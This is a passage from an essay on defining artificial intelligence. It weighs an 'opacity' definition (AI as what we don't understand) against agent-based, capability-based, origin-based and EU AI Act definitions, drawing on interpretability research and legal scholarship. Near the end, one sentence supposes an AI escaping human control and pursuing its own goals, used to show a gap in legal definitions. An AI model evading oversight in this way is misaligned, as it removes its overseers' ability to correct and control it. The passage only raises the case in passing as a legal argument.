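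The natural response is to allow only simple translations. If we may only multiply by a fixed number, the table's third algorithm fails, and the other two differ only in their units, like the same length in feet and in metres. The experiment with Texas and California features is evidence because Lindsey and colleagues used patterns they had already found, not a table made to fit the answer. But nobody has shown that networks store everything in a simple way, and people have to judge which translations count as simple.

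Having too many explanations for a network is different from having none. We can accept two explanations that agree about every input and every experiment. If two explanations agree only on what we have tested, we have a problem, but a further experiment could tell them apart.

### Is intelligence intelligible?

Mathematics therefore shows neither that AI systems are beyond understanding nor that people will manage to understand them. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give four reasons for thinking that intelligence itself can be understood in principle.

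People who doubt that any AI system is impossible to understand can point to the poor record of those who declared something beyond science. Many scientists once thought that physics and chemistry could never explain life. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin said that biologists were returning to the idea of a "vital principle". This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that something can't be understood only because we don't understand it now. It is weaker evidence that scientists will eventually understand every AI system, because we tend to hear about the mysteries they solved.

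They next argue that intelligence has regularities. Bees can build hives but not dams, whereas humans invented nuclear reactors with more or less the same genes that let their ancestors chip stone axes. That would be very surprising if every task needed its own special mechanism, so Yudkowsky and Soares infer that some common pattern lies behind all of these abilities.

They also think there is plainly more to discover about human minds. Your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can, so your behaviour must have some structure that those models leave out. Some people with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word, which suggests that the same calculation happens each time. Both examples show that there is something to find, but not that an explanation would be short enough for a person to follow.

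Finally, researchers already understand parts of the subject, such as Deep Blue and the old advice to prefer simple hypotheses. "My neighbour is a witch" sounds simpler than the equations of electromagnetism, and it was once hard to say why it isn't. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians now have precise ways to measure how simple a hypothesis is and how well evidence supports it.

These arguments are mostly about intelligence in general, whereas the repaired definition is about particular artifacts. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this difference and write that ChatGPT might remain hard to understand after decades of study, since the machinery behind a single habit could be spread over a thousand places in the model. They compare it to a burning log, where nobody can predict which splinter will become the first ember to drift west, even though chemists understand fire very well.

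If they are right, someone could one day have a good theory of intelligence and still be unable to explain why a chatbot gave a certain answer. The repaired definition doesn't specify whether understanding a chatbot requires only the theory or also an explanation of every answer. If the theory is enough, chatbots are probably not AI. If we also need to explain every answer, they may well be AI, but by that standard we don't understand a burning log either, even in a campfire that somebody built on purpose.

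### A narrowing window

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, are less hopeful. In a 2026 editorial in *Science*, they warn that people have less and less time in which to understand AI. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they argue that AI is advancing faster than our understanding of how it works, partly because AI systems now design and refine other AI systems. Meanwhile, AI systems are learning more about us, including our fears and our need to belong.

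*When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) quotes Horvitz and West's warning that, without sustained efforts, we may depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". They would have no reason to call for such efforts if they thought that nobody could ever understand these systems. They treat the opportunity to understand them as narrowing but still open.

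Horvitz and West could therefore be right, and so could Yudkowsky and Soares. Researchers might eventually explain every model, but only after people have moved on to newer ones, and Horvitz and West are concerned with the models people are using.

Whether the lag grows depends on how fast explanation improves. AI systems also help with explanation, as they did when Tigges and colleagues studied neurons. If such tools improve as quickly as the models they explain, the lag may not grow. People would then have to decide how far to trust an explanation from another system they only partly understand.

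Pettersen thinks complete technical transparency is probably impossible, because no one person could understand every part of a modern system. He suggests that a system is intelligible in practice if people can investigate and challenge it at the level that matters for its use. They should be able to find out what information an assessment relies on, what the designers optimised the system for, how uncertain the answer is and who is responsible if it causes harm.

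This standard is more useful to a patient or a borrower than a description of every neuron. It is also easier to meet, since a company could answer most of Pettersen's questions about a language model without knowing its mechanism. A system could therefore be intelligible in his sense and still count as opaque if the definition is read as requiring a mechanism and a general rule.

### Impossible, too costly or too much for one person

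People who say that nobody can understand a system may mean that understanding it is impossible, that it would take too many resources, or that it is too much for one person. The repaired definition has a different problem in each case.

If "do not understand" means "cannot understand", calling a system an AI requires a proof, or something close to one, that understanding it is impossible. Nobody has given one for any language model. The clearest impossibility results are about procedures that must work for every program, or about what follows from a fixed set of axioms. We would therefore have no grounds for calling any existing system an AI.

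If they mean that understanding a system would take too much time or computing power, the answer depends on the available methods and computers. Our imaginary computer would take about a minute to test every black-and-white image of 6 × 6 pixels, but one that tested only a thousand images a second would take about two years. If the time or computing power needed decides what counts as AI, a network could stop being AI when somebody buys a faster computer. The defender adopted the repaired definition to avoid changes like this.

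A group can do many things that are too much for one person. Examining the neurons behind a single Gemma 3 token would take one person two years, but 600 people could do it in an eight-hour day. They would then have to combine what they had learned, which is harder to divide up. Groups do manage such work, though, as in the collaboration that settled the five-state busy beaver problem.

Computers can also check things that nobody understands. If someone found a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a computer could check it even if nobody could follow it. Similarly, software might one day prove that a network never recommends a lethal dose of a drug. A hospital would have good reason to want such a proof, even if nobody understood how the network worked.

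If AI included everything too complex for one person to understand, an airliner would count, and so would a laptop with no AI software on it. Neither would count if AI included only what a group of people with tools cannot understand. Whether language models would count by that standard depends on how much interpretability research can explain, which nobody knows yet.

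## Which definitions of AI do better?

The main alternatives to the opacity definition classify a system by what it does, how it handles the unexpected or where its rules came from. They have awkward cases too, but under them, explaining how a system works never changes whether it is an AI.

Wang describes a system as receiving a series of inputs P, passing through a series of internal states S and performing a series of actions A. Someone simulating a brain tries to match a human in all three, while a machine in the imitation game has to match only P and A. Other researchers look for a function F that turns a history of inputs into sensible actions, whatever the states in between. The rival definitions classify a machine by its inputs, states, actions or function, whereas the opacity definition classifies it by our knowledge of F and of how the states carry it out.

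### Agents that perceive and act

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote one of the leading textbooks on AI. Its 1995 edition sorted the definitions in eight other textbooks into four groups, according to whether machines should think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. In *That's AI?*, Sweeney (2003) classified 996 works of AI research from the book's bibliography. All but nine aimed at rational thought or action, and only 27 modelled humans.

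Russell and Norvig build their account on agents. In their 2021 edition, quoted in *A.I. go by many names* (Dahlke, 2024), they expect a computer agent to work autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over time, adapt to change and pursue goals. A rational agent acts to get the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. For example, a delivery robot might have to choose between a long route that always takes 15 minutes and a short one that takes 10 minutes if clear and 40 if blocked. If the short route has a 20% chance of being blocked, its expected time is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 minutes, so the robot should take the long one. The robot can be an AI even though we understand this choice completely.

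The definition is less clear about very simple programs. Dahlke's example is linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits a set of points. The program takes in data, minimises an error and improves as more data arrive, so it arguably perceives, pursues a goal and adapts. Dahlke would exclude it because it only fits a model that a person has chosen, whereas a neural network develops its own concepts. But some kinds of regression also select variables, and Dahlke admits that this makes the distinction harder to draw.

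The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises other objections in *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). He discusses a widely quoted sentence in which Russell and Norvig supposedly define AI as designing and building agents, although he could not find it in his copy of their book. Under that definition, a program that evolved inside a computer might not count as AI, because nobody designed it. He also asks why an AI must act at all, since a machine might spend all its time thinking about its own internal states.

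### Artificial and intelligent

Schwitzgebel proposes "the obvious way" of defining AI: something is an AI if and only if it is both artificial and intelligent. He avoids the word "machine" because the human body is a machine in one standard sense. He avoids "computer" because people who did arithmetic for a living used to be called computers, and some future AI may not be a computer.

Schwitzgebel uses examples to set the limits of "artificial" and "intelligent". If we are too generous with "intelligent", a flywheel qualifies, since it stores and releases energy as needed to keep an engine running smoothly. If we are too strict, we exclude the rule-based programs of the 1960s to 1980s. He wants a moderate reading that includes standard examples such as ELIZA, Deep Blue and ChatGPT, and excludes whatever we ordinarily regard as natural or unintelligent. Even the standard examples can be disputed,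 since Sweeney reports that IBM's web pages about the 1997 match claimed Deep Blue did not use AI.

Schwitzgebel's hard cases include computers made of DNA, small robots made of frog cells and systems that contain nerve tissue. If a laboratory grew human neurons on a chip and trained them to steer a toy car, it would be hard to say whether the result was artificial, because the laboratory made the system on purpose but evolution shaped the neurons. It would be equally hard to say whether the system was an artifact, so the case gives no reason to prefer the opacity definition.

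"Intelligent" is harder to define. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. It argues that there is no natural way to combine those goals and environments into a single score. For example, a self-driving car can find its way to city hall but can't submit a legal chess move, and the reverse is true of a chess program.

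Measuring how well researchers understand a network raised the same difficulty. It matters less here because a system needs only modest intelligence to count as AI, and most standard examples have more than enough in some respect.

Still, ordinary judgements of intelligence may change. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the law professor Paul Weitzel describes an experiment in which Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin asked some people to read about advances in AI and others to read about trees. Those who read about AI then rated attributes that AI lacks as more essential to being human than the other group did. If people raise their standard for intelligence in the same way, Schwitzgebel's boundary will move with it. Santoro and Monin didn't ask which machines are AI, so their experiment is only indirect evidence.

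Schwitzgebel's definition agrees well with ordinary usage because it leaves the difficult judgement to us. It doesn't help someone who can't decide whether a spam filter is intelligent. Of Carnap's four requirements, it does well on similarity and simplicity but badly on exactness.

### Adapting with too little knowledge

Wang tries to be more exact by defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A payroll program doesn't qualify, because it has every rule it needs and enough time to apply them. A delivery robot in an unfamiliar town might qualify. It has no complete map and can't compare every route before the parcel is due, so it has to guess. If it gets stuck in a street market one Saturday and avoids that street on later Saturdays, it has adapted.

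Wang wants to avoid definitions that shift with the AI effect, such as one based on problems that only a human mind can solve. He also points out that people usually don't see intelligence in a program that tries every possibility, even if it always finds the answer. His definition therefore excludes the tic-tac-toe player. It probably excludes Deep Blue too, because Deep Blue did not learn from its games, although it had too little time to search every line.

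Language models fit Wang's definition less clearly. Weitzel notes that GPT-4 does not change its weights in response to users' feedback. A model can use what a user told it earlier in a conversation, but whether this is enough adaptation is debatable. Models also learn a great deal in training, but Wang thinks that machine learning, in which one algorithm produces another that performs the task, is a restricted version of how people learn. His definition may therefore exclude the systems that most people now regard as the leading examples of AI. He can accept this more easily than Schwitzgebel could, because he is setting a goal for research rather than describing how people use the word.

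In a reply to Wang, Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin suggest that success at tasks should count for somewhat more. This seems right, because a robot that changes its route every day and never delivers a parcel is adapting, but nobody would praise its intelligence.

Wang's view is nearly the reverse of the opacity definition. If intelligence is a set of principles, he argues, then people who build an AI must have understood those principles well enough to program them. The AI might solve some problems better than we can, but we would still understand it because it would always follow principles we know. The success of trained systems shows that people can also get impressive abilities without knowing the principles first. Wang could reply that such systems are not intelligent in his sense, but that would be hard to accept about the most capable systems in existence.

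### Where the rules came from

We could instead define an AI as an artifact whose working rules came from search or training rather than directly from a programmer. Weitzel recommends that lawmakers use a similar definition. He compares two robot vacuum cleaners. A programmer tells the first when to turn, while the second bumps into walls, records the collisions and works out a better path. The collision data determine at least part of the second robot's instructions.

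If AI is defined by a system's origin, an inspector can usually check the maker's records without judging how intelligent the system is or how well anyone understands it. Language models count as AI under this definition, as do Thompson's evolved circuit and the network that adds on a clock with 113 hours.

But expert systems and Deep Blue don't count as AI under the definition, because people wrote nearly all of their rules. Weitzel accepts a similar exclusion because he wants to regulate the most powerful systems, which use machine learning. The definition is much less convincing as a description of how people have used the term since 1955.

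The definition also includes some trivial programs. If I train a network with one weight until the weight reaches 3, and you type in a 3, we have identical programs but only mine counts as an AI. This is odd but not absurd, since a handmade cup may also be indistinguishable from one made in a factory. The busy beaver machines are a bigger problem, because people found them by searching through millions of tables. To exclude them, the definition would have to require that the makers were searching for something that does a useful task.

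### The case against a single definition

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, declines to define AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Even in the 1955 proposal, she says, it was a marketing term, used to tie together diverse problems for a funder. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, recommend products, match photographs of faces and produce text. Bender thinks that giving these one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly, when they are separate systems built for separate purposes.

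This is a good description of a protein program and a face matcher, but it fits language models less well. Andrew Lea, who writes for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, points out that one such model can tackle different problems when the user changes the prompt. A term can also be useful even if it covers very different things, as "vehicle" covers both bicycles and trains. Dahlke thinks umbrella terms help social scientists study large changes that no single technology accounts for, such as the economic effects of AI.

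Bender says that people who discuss AI without a working definition risk incoherence, and that attempts to define it usually fail unless they focus on the particular technologies under discussion. A hospital deciding whether to buy a program for reading X-rays would lose little by following her advice, because it needs to know how often the program misses a tumour and can find this out without calling the program AI.

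She would probably like the opacity definition even less than the others. In a footnote, she calls it "quite suspect" when promoters of language models describe the source of their systems' abilities as mysterious. She writes that they infer these abilities from scores on a limited set of tests, and that the model may only be producing likely words while the testers see reasoning. Her suspicion is healthy, because a company can make an ordinary product sound impressive by calling it mysterious. But the interpretability researchers who found an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin were trying to reduce the mystery, and they relied on experiments inside the model as well as on its test scores.

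### Article 3(1)

Lawmakers often do need a general definition, because people have to know which systems a law covers. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an "AI system". In its guidelines, the European Commission divides the definition into seven elements:

1. The system is "machine-based".
2. Its makers designed it to work with "varying levels of autonomy".
3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".
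4. It has "explicit or implicit objectives".
5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. These can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, among other things.
7. They "can influence physical or virtual environments".

The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a model with fixed weights can still be an AI system. The Commission treats inference as the essential feature that separates AI from other software. It reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to how people build a system. The builders must have used either machine learning or an approach based on logic and encoded knowledge.

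*European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission published a draft of these guidelines on 6 February 2025. The formal text is dated 29 July. Under the guidelines, AI includes spam filters that learn from labelled emails, robot arms that learn by trial and error, language models and early medical expert systems. It excludes spreadsheets, database searches, programs that predict tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and a minimax chess program. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

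The Commission's guidelines exclude machine learning models that approximate clouds or turbulence to speed up a weather simulation. Such a model could be a neural network that nobody understands, which the opacity definition would count as AI. But the guidelines include expert systems, which the opacity definition would leave out because people understand them.

One remark in the guidelines does resemble the AI effect. The Commission says that many years of established use may indicate that a kind of system does only basic data processing. But people can use something for a long time without fully understanding how it works, as they have with anaesthetics.

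### One hundred legal definitions

Weitzel collected one hundred policies and laws about AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and sorted the wording of their definitions by hand. The table shows how many contained each element.

| Element | Policies and laws out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Autonomy or decision-making** | 54 |
| **A "system"** | 48 |
| **What the system runs on, usually a machine** | 48 |
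| **Learning or adapting** | 46 |
| **Producing outputs** | 42 |
| **Imitating human abilities** | 36 |
| **Objectives** | 33 |
| **No definition at all** | 32 |
| **Inference or reasoning** | 31 |
| **A particular technique** | 17 |

A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that, in Weitzel's view, would cover a dollar-store calculator. One reason is that "inference" can be read very broadly. A chart that converts cups to litres contains a very simple model of the world, 0.24 litres to a cup, and produces new information from it. If this counts as inference, so does what a mercury thermometer or a sundial does. Weitzel thinks even Microsoft Word and Minecraft fit the wording of the EU's AI Act.

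The Act's introductory text says that inference goes beyond "basic data processing". Weitzel calls this incoherent because Turing showed that his tape machines, which do only basic data processing, can carry out any computation. On this view, a language model just does a lot of basic data processing. But things made of the same basic parts can still be told apart, as a novel can from a shopping list, though both consist of letters. Weitzel's stronger objection is that the Act doesn't say where basic processing ends. The Commission's examples help with that, although a court need not follow them.

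Weitzel did not include opacity in the elements he counted. The closest his article comes is a passage, which he attributes to recital 12 of the AI Act, that would exempt programs that automate calculations people would otherwise have "carried out manually and fully understood". The parts of recital 12 that the Commission quotes contain nothing like this, so the attribution may be mistaken. In any case, exempting some calculations that people understand would not make every program that we don't understand an AI.

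Opacity matters more in the duties that the law imposes once a system counts as AI. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people who deploy them can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also document the relevance of a system's different parameters. Weitzel doubts that this is feasible for a language model, whose individual weights may have no meaning on their own. If Weitzel is right, the duty may be badly written, but it draws attention to the problem of opacity. It also applies to high-risk AI systems that people understand well, whose makers can comply more easily.

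### If a law defined AI by opacity

Suppose a country required makers to register and audit every AI, and defined AI as any program its maker doesn't understand. A firm could then escape the law by claiming to understand its product.

Suppose that complying costs the firm €2 million a year, a consultant charges €50,000 for a report saying that the firm understands its program, and the fine for a false claim is €10 million. If *p* is the chance of being caught that year, the false claim costs the firm €50,000 + *p* × €10 million on average, which is cheaper than complying if *p* is below 19.5%. To deter the firm, the regulator would have to catch about one false claim in five or impose a much larger fine.

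To catch false claims, the regulator would need a way to measure understanding. It might ask the firm to predict what its program will do with new inputs. But if the program is a spam filter that lets through 95% of emails, anyone can score 95% by guessing that it will let every email through. A firm that scores 98% has removed only three-fifths of the errors in that guess. The firm could also get a perfect score by secretly running a copy of the filter, without understanding it at all.

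A better test would be for the regulator to hide a change in the program's mechanism and ask the firm what effect it will have. The regulator would still have to decide how many changes to test and how accurate the answers must be. It would also still have to choose between the measures that gave different answers for two language models. It might have to repeat the test whenever the firm retrained the program.

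Understanding has no unit that everyone accepts, and regulators already struggle with quantities that are much easier to define, such as computing power and money. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train. Less than four months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with leading ones and said it had cost about $5.5 million, though some people doubted the figure. Weitzel uses the case to show that thresholds go out of date and that regulators may have trouble checking what firms report.

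Weitzel suggests that vague laws deter cautious developers and appeal to those who like taking risks and expect to exploit the vagueness. The opacity definition would favour firms with confident lawyers over firms whose engineers admit what they don't know.

Defining AI by opacity would also give firms some good incentives. A firm might pay for interpretability research or choose a simpler model so that it could honestly leave the law's scope. But the government could create the same incentives by offering lighter audits to any firm that can explain its product. The opacity definition would release a firm that fully understood its product from every duty in the law, including those unrelated to opacity, such as the duty to register an autonomous weapon.

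Weitzel finds a similar flaw in laws that define AI by "human-defined objectives". An AI that escaped human control and pursued other goals would no longer fit the definition, so the rules meant to restrain it wouldn't apply. In both cases, the law stops covering a machine because of a change that doesn't make the machine safe.

Even if every firm were honest, a program that counted as ordinary software when its developer sold it could count as AI when sold by a licensee who didn't understand it. If the regulator's understanding counted instead, a program could stop being AI because the regulator hired better engineers.

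Lea would avoid these problems by requiring any system that affects people's welfare to explain its decisions, since a wrongly refused mortgage does the same harm whether the cause is a neural network, a database error or a mistake in the specification.

### Five cases

The table applies each definition to five artifacts. The minimax player is the program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe, and the explained network is the one that adds hours on a 113-hour clock. The table uses the strict reading of the opacity definition, in which "we" means the best experts.

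| Definition | Calculator | Minimax player | Anaesthetic | Explained network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opacity** | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes, for now |
| **Agent that perceives and acts** | No | Arguably | No | Probably not | Yes, at least when it works as an agent |
| **Artificial and intelligent** | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| **Adapts with too little knowledge** | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
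| **Rules came from search or training** | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **EU AI Act, read with the guidelines** | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

It is unclear whether the explained network counts as AI under the EU's definition. It learned from data, which suggests that it does, but the guidelines exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. A one-line formula does modular addition perfectly, but it isn't obvious whether the formula should count as such a rule.

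Most people would agree that a calculator and an anaesthetic are not AI and that a language model is. Four of the definitions get all three of these columns right. It is unclear whether Wang's definition includes the language model. It is also unclear whether the opacity definition excludes the anaesthetic, and its classification of the language model may change.

Two cases outside the table separate the definitions further. Schwitzgebel's definition includes Deep Blue, and the agent definition can include it too, but the other four exclude it. The undecided six-state machines count as AI only under the opacity definition, or under the definition by origin if any kind of search is enough. Schwitzgebel's definition therefore best describes how people use the term, although it explains the least. The definition by origin is more useful to an inspector who needs a quick and stable answer about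 modern software.

### Opacity as a symptom

All of the rival definitions allow that AI systems are often opaque. Nathan Wood adopts Wang's definition in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) and infers that some unpredictability and opacity are likely to remain in any AI, because a system that adapts and acts on incomplete information will rarely be wholly predictable. On this account, opacity is a consequence of what makes the system an AI.

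Wood and Wang could both be right about whether AI is comprehensible, even though they seem to disagree. We might know the principles by which the delivery robot learns and still be unable to predict its route on a particular Saturday, because we don't know everything that has happened to it.

Lea's definition comes closer to including opacity. He defines applied AI as systems that acquire, manipulate and exploit knowledge, and whose behaviour may change with experience or is "not constrained to be predictable or deterministic". But a system that is allowed to be unpredictable may still be predictable, and Lea counts the knowledge in a hand-written chess program as AI knowledge. He separately suggests that powerful AI, which works out its own ways of representing knowledge, might be unavoidably opaque, but his definition does not depend on this.

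The definition by origin explains most clearly why we so often don't understand AI systems, because training selects rules for low error and not for readability. It also allows for exceptions such as the addition network, which happened to learn a tidy method.

Opacity can be useful evidence that a program is AI, even though it would make a bad definition of AI. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs are AI by some other definition, and that people don't understand 80 of those 100 or 45 of the other 900. Then 64% of the 125 opaque programs are AI, compared with 10% of all the programs. But using opacity as the definition would misclassify 65 programs, the 45 opaque ones that aren't AI and the 20 AI systems that people understand.

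Treating opacity as a symptom also makes "we don't understand AI" a claim that evidence could overturn. If AI is by definition what we don't understand, that claim is true whatever researchers discover, and "researchers have explained this AI" contradicts itself, even though explaining AI is what interpretability researchers are trying to do.
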